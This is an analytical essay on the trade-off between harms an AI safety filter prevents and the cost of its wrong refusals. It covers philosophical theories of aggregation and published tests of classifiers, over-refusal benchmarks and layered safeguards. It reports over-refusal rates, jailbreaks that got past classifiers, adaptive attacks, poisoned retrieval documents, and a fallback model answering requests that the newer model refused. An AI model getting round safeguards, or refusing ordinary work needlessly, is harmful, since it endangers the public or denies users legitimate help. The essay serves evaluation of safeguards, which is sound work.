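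But the torturers all act on the same thousand victims, so the example shows only that unnoticeable losses can add up within one person's life, which few people dispute. It leaves open whether they add up across different people, when no one person suffers the total.

Parfit (2003), in *Justifiability to each person*, offered a separate argument that many small losses can add up to a large one. Suppose we would rather give one person an extra year of life than give a million others an extra minute each. Now suppose a community of just over a million people makes this choice once in favour of each member. Everyone gains a year but gives up a minute on each of the million or so other occasions. A year contains about half a million minutes, so each person gives up about two years in total and ends up about a year worse off.

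A 2012 blog post, *Parfit on aggregation and iteration*, endorses this argument. A commenter objected that a choice can be wrong to make a million times without being wrong to make once, just as one dose of a painkiller is harmless but 50 doses in an hour are not. The blogger replied that a late dose is dangerous because of the earlier ones, while the value of each extra year doesn't depend on how many other people receive one.

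The objection is weak in the case of a filter, which does make the same trade repeatedly. A more important condition is that everyone takes a turn at receiving the year, because Parfit's community ends up worse off only for that reason. If some people always lose and others always gain, repeating the trade doesn't make everyone worse off, and the argument no longer applies.

### Comparing people one at a time

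The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon devised the best-known example against adding up small losses. Jones, a technician, has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station and is suffering extremely painful electric shocks. To rescue Jones now, the station would have to interrupt a World Cup match. Most people think it should, whether a million people are watching or a billion.

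Scanlon's theory, contractualism, holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. People can reject a principle only because of how it would affect their own lives. Jones can object to being left in agony, and any viewer can reply only that they would miss part of a match. The viewers have no further complaint as a crowd, because nobody experiences their combined disappointment. Likewise, a developer who loosened a filter could tell a victim's family only that many other people had each been saved ten minutes.

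Taken strictly, this method can't explain why a rescuer should save five strangers on one rock rather than one stranger on another, since each of the six has the same complaint. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, calls the strict version a mistake. A lone stranger who objects to the rescue of the five must consider all five people's reasons for wanting to live. Those reasons add up for the lone stranger in the ordinary way, as they do for a parent who leaves work early because two family members each want something.

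Scanlon therefore counts the number of people affected only where their reasons are relevant to the decision, and relevance doesn't depend only on the size of their losses. The number of viewers matters when the station schedules routine maintenance, but not once Jones is in agony, because the need to rescue him cancels whatever the station had promised its viewers and so leaves no obligations to add up. Scanlon admits he knows of no satisfactory general account of when many lesser burdens outweigh fewer greater ones.

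On this revised view, a company's promises to paying customers could count when it chooses between two equally protective filters, but not when it decides whether to prevent someone's severe suffering. Scanlon also holds that a person can object to the cumulative effect of a principle on their own life. If a filter interrupts a virologist twice a day, the virologist can therefore object to a year of interruptions, not just the latest ten-minute one.

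### Counting only losses of similar size

Many people think we should save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than one person from death. Many also think we should save one person from death rather than any number of people from a very minor harm. *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) proposed a principle called Aggregate Relevant Claims that fits both judgments.

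Patrick Tomlin's *On Limited Aggregation* sets out the principle step by step. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help, which is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they are to begin with. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim that competes with it. We then add up the strengths of the relevant claims on each side and help the side with the larger total.

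Ten minutes lost to a wrong refusal are presumably irrelevant when weighed against a death, but they may be relevant when weighed against the theft of someone's password. The same wrong refusals could therefore count against a fraud filter but not against a biology filter.

The principle's main problem is consistency. Mann defends the principle in *The relevance view* but reports Tomlin's objection that such views violate plausible consistency constraints. These views also recreate the trolley driver's predicament, because many small injuries can outweigh a slightly larger one at each step of Norcross's chain but can never outweigh a death. Joe Horton, another critic, showed that combining two decisions into one can reverse the answer to each.

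Suppose that a death is as bad as ten lost legs and a lost leg is as bad as 50 lost fingers, and that fingers are relevant against legs, and legs against a death, but fingers are not relevant against a death. In one decision we can prevent either one death or 12 lost legs, and we should save the legs. In another we can prevent either ten lost legs or 1,000 lost fingers, and we should save the fingers, which are worth 20 legs. If we merge the decisions, we can save either the life and the ten legs or the 12 legs and the 1,000 fingers. The fingers are no longer relevant, because there is a death on the other side. We should therefore save the life and the ten legs, which are together worth 20 legs, rather than the 12 legs.

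A company that reviewed its filters one by one could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one that reviewed them as a package. Hart, in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, accepts that limited aggregation can't avoid such reversals but doesn't think they are devastating. Horton also showed that under some limited views, when both groups gain claims, the losing group can overtake the winning one even though the winning group gained more and stronger claims. Hart considers that result devastating but argues that a limited view can avoid it. Full aggregation has neither problem, but as Hart notes in another paper, it implies that we should leave Jones in agony if that prevents enough fleeting itches.

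### Judging before and after the fact

In these examples we know who will suffer what. But a filter slightly burdens every user, and without it each user would have a tiny chance of being the victim of an attack that it would have stopped. In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) defended ex ante contractualism as a way of "counting the numbers" in such cases without adding up different people's losses. On this view, a person's claim depends on what they can expect from a policy before anyone knows how it will turn out, and we should satisfy the strongest individual claim. Its rival, ex post contractualism, compares how people actually end up, including any victims.

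Suppose that a filter would save 100 lives a year among 100 million users, that nobody can tell whose, and that a typical victim would lose 40 years. Without the filter, each user therefore faces a one-in-a-million chance of losing 40 years, which is an average loss of 21 minutes. If the filter takes ten minutes a year from each user, it is in every user's interest, and we can conclude this without adding one person's minutes to another's. If it takes 30 minutes, it is against every user's interest, so the company should drop it if we judge by prospects. But the company should keep it if we judge by outcomes, because otherwise 100 people will die, and nobody else loses more than half an hour by keeping it. Under full aggregation, the company should drop it, since users would lose 50 million hours and the victims would gain only 35 million.

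Including people who never use the chatbot changes the answer again. If they run the same risk of dying in an attack as users do, each of them gains the equivalent of 21 minutes from the filter and loses nothing, while each user has a net loss of nine minutes. Non-users now have the strongest claim, so the company should keep the filter even when it judges by prospects.

Critics of the ex ante view object that it makes too much depend on what we know. If the company learned the names of the 100 victims, each victim would have a claim to 40 years of life, and the company would have to keep the filter, even though the number of deaths at stake hadn't changed. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, lists this sensitivity to irrelevant information about identity among the view's faults. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* adds that the view often can't explain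 why victims of useful but risky practices deserve compensation. After all, the practice may have been a good bet for them beforehand.

*On Ex Ante Contractualism* concludes that contractualists should judge by outcomes. But almost any activity on a large scale will eventually kill someone, so a strict comparison of outcomes would seem to rule out air travel for pleasure. Suikkanen proposes counting both the harm that people suffer and the risks they have to live under. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting a complaint only for objective risk, not for uncertainty that merely reflects our ignorance. If an attacker has already chosen a town, for example, its residents' complaints wouldn't be discounted just because nobody else knows which town it is.

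### A minute for sixty people

Transport planners have a simpler version of this dispute, over whether saving sixty people a minute each is worth as much as saving one person an hour. Forster (2015) explains in *DfT revises the value of time* that time savings are typically the largest economic benefit in appraisals of new transport infrastructure, and that savings of a few minutes each soon add up over millions of travellers. Without the small savings, many schemes would look much less worthwhile.

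One argument against counting small time savings is that nobody can do much with a minute. One reply is that planners could then make the benefit of any road disappear by building it in stages, since ten improvements that each saved a minute would count for nothing even though a single ten-minute improvement would count in full. Another reply holds even if only larger blocks of time are useful. Suppose travellers can use time only in ten-minute blocks and already have zero to nine minutes to spare. One more minute then completes a block for about one traveller in ten, who gains ten useful minutes, so the average gain is still one minute. These replies work less well for a half-second delay before a chatbot's answer, because users may spend that time thinking anyway.

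Surveys haven't settled the matter. Daly, Tsang and Rohr (2014), in *The value of small time savings for non-business travel*, reviewed the policies of eleven governments and surveys since the 1960s in which people choose between hypothetical journeys. They found that the method has shortcomings for small savings, and argued for returning to data on what travellers actually do.

Official methods for valuing travel time vary. The UK Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.3 User and Provider Impacts* gives working and non-working time separate values, so planners who add up minutes don't treat them all alike. The Welsh Government's *Ministerial position statement to assist Welsh Transport Appraisal Guidance (WelTAG) 2022 users* describes an approach that calculates the value of savings under five minutes separately, on the ground that travellers can't use them effectively. Wales itself goes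 further, partly because its government wants people to drive less. Its planners must give two overall results for each scheme, one with the value of all changes in journey time and one without it.

An AI developer could likewise assess a filter twice, once counting the smallest losses and once leaving them out. If both results favoured the filter, the developer would not need to settle whether those losses count.

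*Do small savings in travel time matter?* (Riley, 2018) mentions critics who reject such calculations altogether because they hold that some things, such as a person's life, have infinite value. A planner who took that literally would have to keep lowering the speed limit as long as doing so saved anyone.

### Rose's prevention paradox

In public health, it is often the benefits that are small and widespread. Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, contrasted a high-risk approach, which protects the people most susceptible to a disease, with a population approach, which tackles its causes across the whole population. Suppose 10,000 people have a 10% risk of a disease and another 990,000 have a 0.5% risk. The smaller group will have 1,000 cases and the larger group 4,950. Halving the risk in the smaller group would prevent 500 cases, while cutting everyone's risk by a fifth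 would prevent 1,190. Yet for most people, the risk would fall only from 0.5% to 0.4%.

This is Rose's prevention paradox. As Cambridge Public Health's *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* puts it, a policy can be "brilliant for the population" but make only a marginal difference to any individual. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, sees in it a conflict between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. Judging by each person's prospects favours those most at risk, because each of them would gain five percentage points from the targeted measure, while most people would gain only a tenth of a point from the general one. John argues that this approach fits our intuitions in many such cases, but perhaps not in all.

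A filter on everyone's requests spreads its benefits and side effects thinly, so both are easy to miss. Rose noted that everyone in Scotland has soft water, so a study comparing sick and healthy Scots couldn't show whether soft water was harmful. Comparing users with one another would likewise miss a delay that slows them all equally.

### Four decision rules and one filter

A developer setting a filter has to turn one of these views into a rule. Full aggregation leads to minimising total expected loss. Comparing people one at a time leads to protecting the worst-affected group first. A developer can approximate limited aggregation by counting only losses above some threshold.

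A developer can also cap false positives and get as much protection as possible under the cap, as Cunningham and colleagues did in most of their tests. Or it can fix the level of protection and minimise false positives. Neither approach follows from a particular theory of aggregation. But a cap gives users some assurance that they can rely on the system, and Scanlon thinks people have strong reason to want this kind of assurance.

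Suppose a service has ten million users, 10,000 of them biologists, and each user sends 1,000 harmless requests a year. A wrong refusal wastes ten minutes of a user's time. Without a filter, attacks would kill ten users a year, and nobody can tell which ones. Each person killed loses 40 years of life, or about 350,000 hours. The company can run the filter at one of three settings or have no filter.

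| | No filter | Light | Medium | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 10 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Harmless requests refused | 0 | 0.016% | 0.072% | 0.18% |
| Average loss per ordinary user | 0 | 1 minute | 6 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Average loss per biologist | 0 | 10 hours | 20 hours | 100 hours |
| Total cost (million hours) | 3.50 | 1.67 | 1.90 | 3.35 |
| Total, only losses over an hour per person (million hours) | 3.50 | 1.50 | 0.90 | 1.35 |

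If the company minimises the total hours lost, it chooses the light setting. The medium setting would save two more lives, worth 700,000 hours, but it would take about 830,000 more hours from ordinary users and another 100,000 from biologists.

If the company caps wrong refusals at 0.1% of harmless requests, it will choose the medium setting, the most protective one the cap allows. A cap of 0.05% would lead to the light setting and a cap of 0.2% to the strict one, so the choice of setting depends on the cap. If the company instead required deaths to fall by at least half and then minimised wrong refusals, it would choose the light setting.

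If the company puts the worst-affected people first and judges by outcomes, it chooses the strict setting, because the people who die lose the most. It chooses no filter if it judges by prospects instead, because each user's risk of death without a filter amounts to losing 21 minutes a year, while even the light setting takes ten hours from each biologist.

If the company ignores losses of less than an hour per person per year, ordinary users' lost minutes don't count, and the remaining losses are smallest under the medium setting. But if it applies the same threshold to each refusal separately, it also ignores the biologists' losses, because they too lose only ten minutes at a time. It then chooses the strict setting. Scanlon's point about burdens that accumulate within one life is a reason to apply the threshold to each person's total. The company would also choose the strict setting if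 it followed Voorhoeve and counted only losses comparable to a death, because 100 hours of lost work would hardly qualify.

Much of this disagreement arises because the filter applies to biologists. If the company could exempt them without letting any attackers through, the average user under the light setting would lose one minute to refusals and the equivalent of about eight minutes to the remaining risk of death, compared with 21 minutes without a filter. A company that judged by prospects would now choose the light setting, and so would one that minimised total loss.

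## Laboratory tests of what safeguards stop and what they cost

To choose a filter's setting, developers need to know how many attacks each setting would stop and how many harmless requests it would refuse. They usually estimate both before launch by inviting people to attack the guarded model, or generating attacks by computer, and then sending it harmless prompts and counting the refusals. Both estimates depend heavily on which attackers and prompts they choose.

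### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic calls the written rules behind its 2025 classifiers a "constitution". Claude wrote many sample requests and answers for each kind of content that the rules allow or forbid. Anthropic's researchers varied these, for example by translating them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They then trained the classifiers to tell the allowed content from the forbidden. The training data also included a fixed set of harmless questions from a contractor, to reduce false alarms. When a new threat appears, the researchers can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real ones.

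*Constitutional Classifiers* describes tests of two versions of a safeguard. For the first, a prototype, 183 people spent a total of more than 3,000 hours over two months looking for a universal jailbreak, meaning one approach that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000, and nobody found one. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions and needed too much computing to be practical.

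The researchers then revised the system and tested it on 10,000 computer-generated attack prompts. This is the test in which attack success fell from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled. The rise wasn't statistically significant, but that means only that the sample was too small to rule out no increase. If the true increase were 0.38 points, there would be 380,000 more refusals in every 100 million conversations.

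In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to get past a version of its safeguards that blocked questions about chemical weapons. The safeguards held for five days. By the end of the seventh, four participants had gotten detailed answers to all eight questions, one of them using what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Nearly 14,000 people tried, and 339 got past at least one question. The success rate is a poor measure of the danger, because one person who finds a universal jailbreak can publish it for everyone else.

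In the two-stage successor of 2026, when a probe flags an exchange, a larger classifier scores it too. The system averages the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's, and refuses if the average is too high. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the classifier tend to miss different attacks, so together they let fewer through than either does alone. On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, a probe paired with a classifier also did better than a pair of classifiers, which cost more to run.

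Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours looking for a universal jailbreak of the successor, one that would work on all eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models graded each answer against a checklist and counted it as harmful if it scored at least half as high as an answer from an unguarded model. Nobody got harmful answers to all eight. The one serious weakness, an attack that worked on more than five questions, took 30 hours to find. On the older design, attackers had found four jailbreaks that worked on all eight, after 27 hours on average.

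The rounds of testing used different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards partway through. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the choice of model matters little because the classifiers largely determine how well a system resists attacks. The choice of attackers may matter more. Paid testers found no universal jailbreak for an intermediate two-stage version, but experts outside the reward programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

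### Test sets for over-refusal

Researchers measure over-refusal with collections of harmless prompts that a crude filter would probably refuse. XSTest, from 2023, contains 250 of them, including one that asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. For the later OR-Bench, language models rewrote harmful requests into harmless ones that still look suspicious. Its hard subset consists of prompts chosen because models often refused them.

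Difficult prompts are useful in tests because they produce enough errors to count. If a filter wrongly refuses one ordinary request in 2,000, a test on 250 ordinary requests will most likely find no errors. But the error rate on difficult prompts applies only to prompts of that kind.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, tested two guard models, which are classifiers that read a request before the main model does. The test used 200 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, 100 hard and 100 ordinary. Their figures imply that WildGuard blocked 78 of the hard prompts and 13 of the ordinary ones, while Llama Guard 3 blocked ten and one. Quoting only the results for hard prompts would make WildGuard look six times as obstructive as quoting only those for ordinary prompts. Even 13% is far above the rates that developers report from live traffic.

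Newer tests pair each harmless prompt with a harmful one on the same subject. For example, someone analysing a malicious program during an authorised investigation uses much the same vocabulary as someone who wants to adapt it for an attack. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) assembled 450 such pairs to test probes on five openly available models. Schwarz first trained each probe on 100 plainly harmful requests and 100 everyday ones, and set its threshold to catch about 95% of harmful requests.

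At these thresholds, each probe blocked zero to three of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts. On the main set of 70 pairs, each blocked 66 to 70 of the harmful requests, but also 48 to 69 of the harmless ones. At the same threshold, one probe had a false-positive rate of 1.2% on XSTest and 98.6% on the pairs.

The likely explanation is that XSTest puts alarming words into innocent questions, while the harmless half of each pair really is about a dangerous subject, and the probes had learned to recognise the subject. Two much simpler classifiers, which used only words and strings of letters, also failed, blocking 66% and 80% of the harmless requests in the pairs.

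The probes scored the harmful request higher in 83% to 93% of pairs. But a harmless request on one subject often scored higher than a harmful request on another, so no single threshold separated harmful from harmless requests well. Even when Schwarz chose new thresholds using the pairs themselves, the average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate was 23% to 33%.

Other kinds of probe, trained on the same broad examples, blocked at most 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. Classifiers trained on the pairs did much better, with an average error of 4% to 11% on three of the models. A developer with this problem would therefore gain more from better training examples than from moving the threshold. The evidence is limited, though, because language models wrote the pairs, one person decided which were harmful, and two of the five models had been altered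 to weaken their refusals.

A developer would need to know how common such prompts are to convert a test result into a rate for ordinary use. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of harmless requests that resemble the ones in Schwarz's pairs, and no other harmless requests. If one harmless request in 1,000 is of this kind, the overall false-positive rate is 0.09%. If one in 100,000 is, the rate is 0.0009%. The test result is 90% in both cases, and test sets don't include data on how common their prompts are in ordinary use. Test sets are still useful for comparing two versions of a filter on the same prompts, and for finding subjects that a filter handles badly.

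### What an extra layer adds

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards separately and together on Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. Their main attack was a program that adapted its prompts to whichever safeguard it faced. They measured false refusals with 100 harmless prompts matched to harmful ones and 400 prompts from OR-Bench.

| | Adapted attacks that succeeded | Matched harmless prompts refused | OR-Bench prompts refused |
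|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 74% | 8% | 16% |
| Priming prompt | 75% | 39% | 86% |
| Guard model | 3% | 26% | 35% |
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 83% | 99.5% |

The priming prompt is a standing instruction that nudges the model towards refusing. It did nothing to stop the adapted attacks, yet it raised the refusal rate on the matched harmless prompts from 8% to 39%. It did help when the attacker reused one ready-made attack without adapting it, cutting the success rate from 32% to 13%. For undisguised harmful requests, the rate fell from 7% to 3%. A developer worried mostly about casual misuse might see some value in the prompt, but would still have to weigh that against the large rise in false refusals.

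Only the guard model stopped most of the adapted attacks. Its benefit depended on the kind of attack, since a different kind succeeded 19% of the time with much less searching. One of the other filters blocked every prompt from one kind of attack and none from another.

The full stack of seven safeguards cut attack success from 74% to 2%, but nearly all of that drop came from the guard model. Adding the other six reduced attack success by less than one percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance in this test, and raised false refusals on the matched prompts by 57 points. Looking only at results for the full stack could make those added refusals seem necessary for the drop in attack success.

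Testing the layers separately would have underestimated the side effects of the whole stack. Sixty of the 100 matched prompts drew a refusal with at least one layer acting alone. The full stack refused those 60 and 23 more. Two of the layers change what the model reads, and together they can produce refusals that neither produces alone.

Thresholds also failed to carry over from one set of prompts to another. Alotaibi and Ahmed set several filters to block 1% of a collection of general instructions. One of these filters, a probe, raised the refusal rate on the matched prompts from the model's usual 8% to 26%.

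These results show the drawback of letting any layer block a request by itself, as in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack, where every layer's false alarms counted. Cunningham and colleagues instead averaged the probe's and classifier's scores and applied one threshold to the result, which lets a developer add a second detector without raising the false-positive rate. Alotaibi and Ahmed deliberately chose a weak model, because a test can't compare safeguards on a model that refuses nearly every attack without them. The percentages in the table would differ on a current commercial system.

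### Refusals the model would have made anyway

When a guarded system refuses an attack, either the guard or the model behind it may be responsible, and published results usually combine the two. When a guard blocks a request, it returns a fixed message and the model never answers, so Zhang and colleagues counted the fixed messages separately from the model's own refusals.

The researchers tested WildGuard in front of two open models, with 100 disguised harmful requests in each test. The guard blocked 28 to 30 of them and the model refused another 34 to 44, so the guard made only 41% to 45% of the refusals. When the requests arrived in a form the guard couldn't read, it blocked none, and every refusal came from the model. When the researchers gave the guard the plain request behind each disguise, it blocked 98 out of 100 and made 99% of the refusals.

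In real use, a guard would receive only the disguised version of a request, but testing software often stores the plain version next to it, and a tester can easily give the guard the plain one by mistake. Zhang and colleagues found this weakness in the design of several published testing programs but didn't identify any published result that it had inflated.

A guard's share of the refusals can still overstate its benefit, because the model might have refused some of the requests that the guard blocked first. Adding the guard reduced attack success by only nine to 20 percentage points, although the guard blocked 28 to 30 requests out of 100. The smaller figures should be used for d in the net-effect formula, because the formula counts only what the new safeguard adds. When the guard could read the plain requests, the apparent benefit was 38 to 59 points, three to six times too large. A developer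 who used those figures would set the break-even ratio far too low.

The same subtraction applies to side effects. Vicuna refused 8% of the matched harmless prompts without a safeguard, so the guard model in Alotaibi and Ahmed's test accounted for 18 percentage points of the 26% refusal rate.

A defence can also easily achieve low attack success by refusing almost everything. The defence with the best safety result in Zhang and colleagues' main comparison refused 74% to 100% of matched harmless requests on Google's Gemini models.

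### Missing false-positive rates

Readers can't spot a defence of that kind if its developers don't publish how often it makes mistakes. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, examined 21 published evaluations of defences against poisoned documents, which attackers plant in the sources that a chatbot consults. Twelve gave no false-positive rate at the threshold the defence used, so readers could not calculate a break-even ratio for them. The proportion may be different for filters on users' requests, which the survey did not cover.

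Some researchers report how well a filter ranks dangerous items above harmless ones, which avoids choosing a threshold. Kumar and Sahaym show with their own filter that this measure can be misleading. After they changed the length of the poisoned documents, the filter still scored a poisoned document above a clean one about 95% of the time. But the scores had shifted, so at the original threshold the filter missed 98.6% of the poisoned documents, up from none. With a new threshold that flagged 5% of clean documents, it would have missed 32%.

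They also ran published defences on their own collections of documents. One designed to flag 1% of clean documents flagged 10%. Another, which had no stated target, flagged 42%. A developer's intended false-positive rate is therefore a poor substitute for a measured one.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

In September 2026 Anthropic released the same model under two names with different safeguards, which makes the effect of the safeguards unusually easy to isolate. Claude Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and has stricter safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser ones, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) compares them on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks that a model completes by typing commands into a computer. The tasks emphasise work such as computational biology, physics simulation, computer-aided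 design and mathematical proofs rather than security. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 55.8%.

The 5.1-point gap amounts to failing about three and a half more of the 66 tasks. TechSpot links the higher score to Mythos's more permissive settings, and Anthropic gives a similar explanation. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) quotes a launch-page footnote that attributes the gap to tasks on which "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". If this is right, the whole gap is a side effect, because stopping a physics simulation doesn't prevent an attack.

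The size of the gap is uncertain. Anthropic ran each task ten times with Mythos 5.1 and 15 times with Fable 5.1, and gives a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points for each score. The standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points, so a 95% confidence interval would run from almost zero to about ten points. paddo concludes that the gap is real, and Anthropic's explanation makes that likely, but its true size could easily be half as large or nearly twice as large. More attempts at the same tasks would reduce this error but wouldn't show whether another set of 66 tasks would set off the filter as often.

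The gap was smaller for the previous pair of models. Mythos 5 scored 45% and Fable 5 scored 42%, a difference that could be due to chance. A public leaderboard put Fable 5 at 44.5% on the same test, almost the same as Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5.

The result also depends on how testers score a task that the safeguards interrupt. On two other tests, OSWorld and AutomationBench, Anthropic gave such tasks a zero, according to a system card passage that paddo quotes. On Terminal-Bench, paddo says, flagged tasks went to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which could still complete some of them. The Terminal-Bench score therefore includes work that users can still get done after an interruption, which scoring those tasks as zero would leave out.

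This makes it hard to infer the number of interventions from the gap. Suppose the interrupted tasks were of average difficulty for Mythos 5.1. If every interrupted task scored zero, the safeguards would have to interrupt about 8% of attempts to produce the 5.1-point gap. If the older model took over and completed 40% of those tasks, the safeguards would have to interrupt about 24% of attempts.

Outside testers faced the same choice with the earlier Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that some ran a "pure" test of the model alone, while others ran a "practical" test that included refusals and fallbacks. Most used Anthropic's API, where they could either send a flagged task to Opus 4.8 or count it as a failure. The pure test better shows what the model can do, and the practical test better shows what a customer gets. Only the difference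 between the two results measures the safeguards' effect. Outsiders couldn't make this comparison with Mythos 5 because Anthropic hadn't released it to the public.

The 5.1 points are not an estimate of what ordinary users lose, because few people ask a chatbot to run long technical jobs at its highest effort setting, and a request for a recipe or a letter is much less likely to set off a cybersecurity filter. According to the footnote, the test also used earlier safeguards, and Anthropic says the ones it released with Fable 5.1 flag fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch. Mythos 5.1 also has safeguards, so the comparison leaves out any side effects the two versions share.

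A customer choosing between models would instead compare Fable 5.1 with Claude Opus 5, whose safeguards are less likely to intervene. Opus 5 scored 52.3% on Terminal-Bench. Fable 5.1 scored slightly higher, even with the losses from its safeguards.

Anthropic also had AI investigators put each version through about 720 simulated investigations and score it for misconduct, such as helping with harmful requests. Fable 5.1, with its filters and fallbacks running, scored as slightly less aligned with Anthropic's intentions than Mythos 5.1. The filter sometimes passed a conversation to an older model, which then answered requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused.

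A safeguard can therefore make a system more willing to help with something harmful. The older model is also less capable, so its help is less useful to an attacker, and Anthropic notes that scores this low mostly reflect a willingness to give slight help. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse on forbidden hacking requests because it ran without the cyber filters. The filters reduced the harm they were built to prevent but slightly worsened the model's behaviour elsewhere.

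### From a test to a deployed system

Attackers in a test have some advantages over real ones. In Anthropic's public demonstration, participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough. A real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions, which is slower and much harder. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it can investigate users who repeatedly set them off and fix weaknesses it finds. But a real attacker may have more time than a paid tester, or better tools, as the experts who broke the intermediate system did.

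A successful jailbreak may also produce a worse answer. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions and found that its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one jailbreak and to 32% under another, but they expect attackers to find jailbreaks that degrade answers less. Attack success rates are therefore most useful for comparing how hard designs are to break, provided that equally skilled people attack each one.

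Tests with harmless prompts end as soon as the model refuses, so they can't show whether a user would rephrase the question and get an answer a minute later, try another chatbot, or give up. The harm from a wrong refusal, c in the net-effect formula, depends on what the user does next.

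## Measuring small side effects in live traffic

A developer has to test a filter on ordinary requests to learn how often it goes wrong on them. The effect is usually tiny, so normal weekly changes in what people ask about could easily hide it. For example, a new filter might raise a model's refusal rate from 1% of conversations to 1.05%. Developers can run the filter silently on real traffic, compare randomly chosen users who have it with others who don't, or check a sample of flagged requests by hand.

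### Running a filter silently

In a shadow deployment, the filter scores live requests without blocking any. The developer can see both how the model answered each request and what the filter would have done, so there is no need for a second group of users. An untested filter's mistakes also don't harm anyone.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a shadow run of a program that checked an AI system's output for fabricated text. One of its rules flagged repeated boilerplate. On the first day, the rule wrongly flagged a star-rating field that about ten content sources legitimately repeated, an error that would have recurred every day in normal use. The developers fixed the rule that day, and the checker then ran for 26 days without flagging anything.

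Twenty-six days without a false alarm are weaker evidence than they seem. If each trial has a chance p of an error, the chance of seeing no errors in n trials is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. By this "rule of three", the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n after n trials with no errors. The checker could therefore still raise a false alarm on up to about one day in nine. It had also wrongly flagged none of four harmless test cases. The rule is too rough for so few cases, but solving (1 − p)^4 = 5% directly gives a possible false-positive rate of up to 53%.

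Under this rule, a developer would need 6,000 harmless requests in a row without a false alarm to show that a filter's false-positive rate is below 0.05%. Measuring a rate of about 0.05% to within a tenth of its value would require about 400 false alarms, which takes about 800,000 harmless requests.

A shadow run can't show how people react to a refusal, because nobody receives one. Someone whose question is blocked may rephrase it three times and set off the filter each time, whereas in a shadow run they would get an answer and move on. The flag rate can therefore change once the filter starts blocking questions.

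### The 0.38-point increase

*Constitutional Classifiers* reports a 0.38-percentage-point rise in refusals, or 19 of the 5,000 conversations that the researchers drew at random from free and paying users' Claude.ai traffic. Anthropic described the rise as not statistically significant, which by the usual convention means that chance alone would produce a difference this large more than 5% of the time.

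Suppose the model by itself refused 1% of the conversations, so that refusals rose from 50 to 69. If these numbers came from two separate groups of 5,000 conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the increase would run from about −0.05 to 0.8 percentage points. The interval includes zero, so the increase isn't statistically significant. But most of the interval lies above zero, and it includes an increase twice as large as the one Anthropic reported.

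Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, warns biologists that a conventional significance test can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect, but not for it. The problem is worst in small studies. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, criticise projects that count a second non-significant result as a successful replication of the first, because researchers can almost always get a non-significant result by using a small enough sample. If Anthropic had compared two groups of 500 conversations, a true increase of 0.38 points would have produced a non-significant result more than nine times in ten.

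Treating the results as a comparison of two separate groups probably also makes the evidence look weaker than it was. The researchers appear to have scored the same 5,000 conversations with and without the classifiers, as they did in a related test on chemistry questions. If so, the classifiers caused all 19 extra refusals, because adding a classifier to a fixed set of answers can only add refusals. A classifier with no effect would have added none, so the increase would be real and only its size uncertain, with a plausible range of about 0.23 to 0.59 points. The published error bars ignore this pairing because they treat each refusal rate separately.

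The 0.38-point figure also applies only to a filter for chemical weapons. Classifiers built by the same method, with rules that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic. The prototype that nobody had fully broken refused about 44% of traffic, which explains why Anthropic considered it impractical.

Even the chemical filter had a much larger effect on people who asked about chemistry. On its own, the model refused 3.6% of 1,000 chemistry-related conversations from the WildChat collection. The classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase in general traffic. On a set of very difficult chemistry questions, the false-positive rate was 26%.

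### An increase is not a refusal rate

Cunningham and colleagues write that the 2025 system had "a refusal rate of 0.38% on production traffic", but the classifiers actually increased the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. If the model alone refused 1% of conversations, the rate with the classifiers would have been 1.38%.

The difference matters because the 0.05% for the new system counts all flagged queries, including any that the model would have refused anyway. It is therefore neither an increase in refusals nor a total refusal rate. If the model would have refused half of the flagged queries, the new system added only 0.025 percentage points to refusals. Comparing 0.05% with the old system's 0.38% understates the improvement for this reason, but the change from counting conversations to counting single queries overstates it. If flags were independent, a conversation of eight queries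 would have about a 0.4% chance of at least one flag under the new system, which is no better than the old figure.

| Filter | Rules cover | Result | What it counts |
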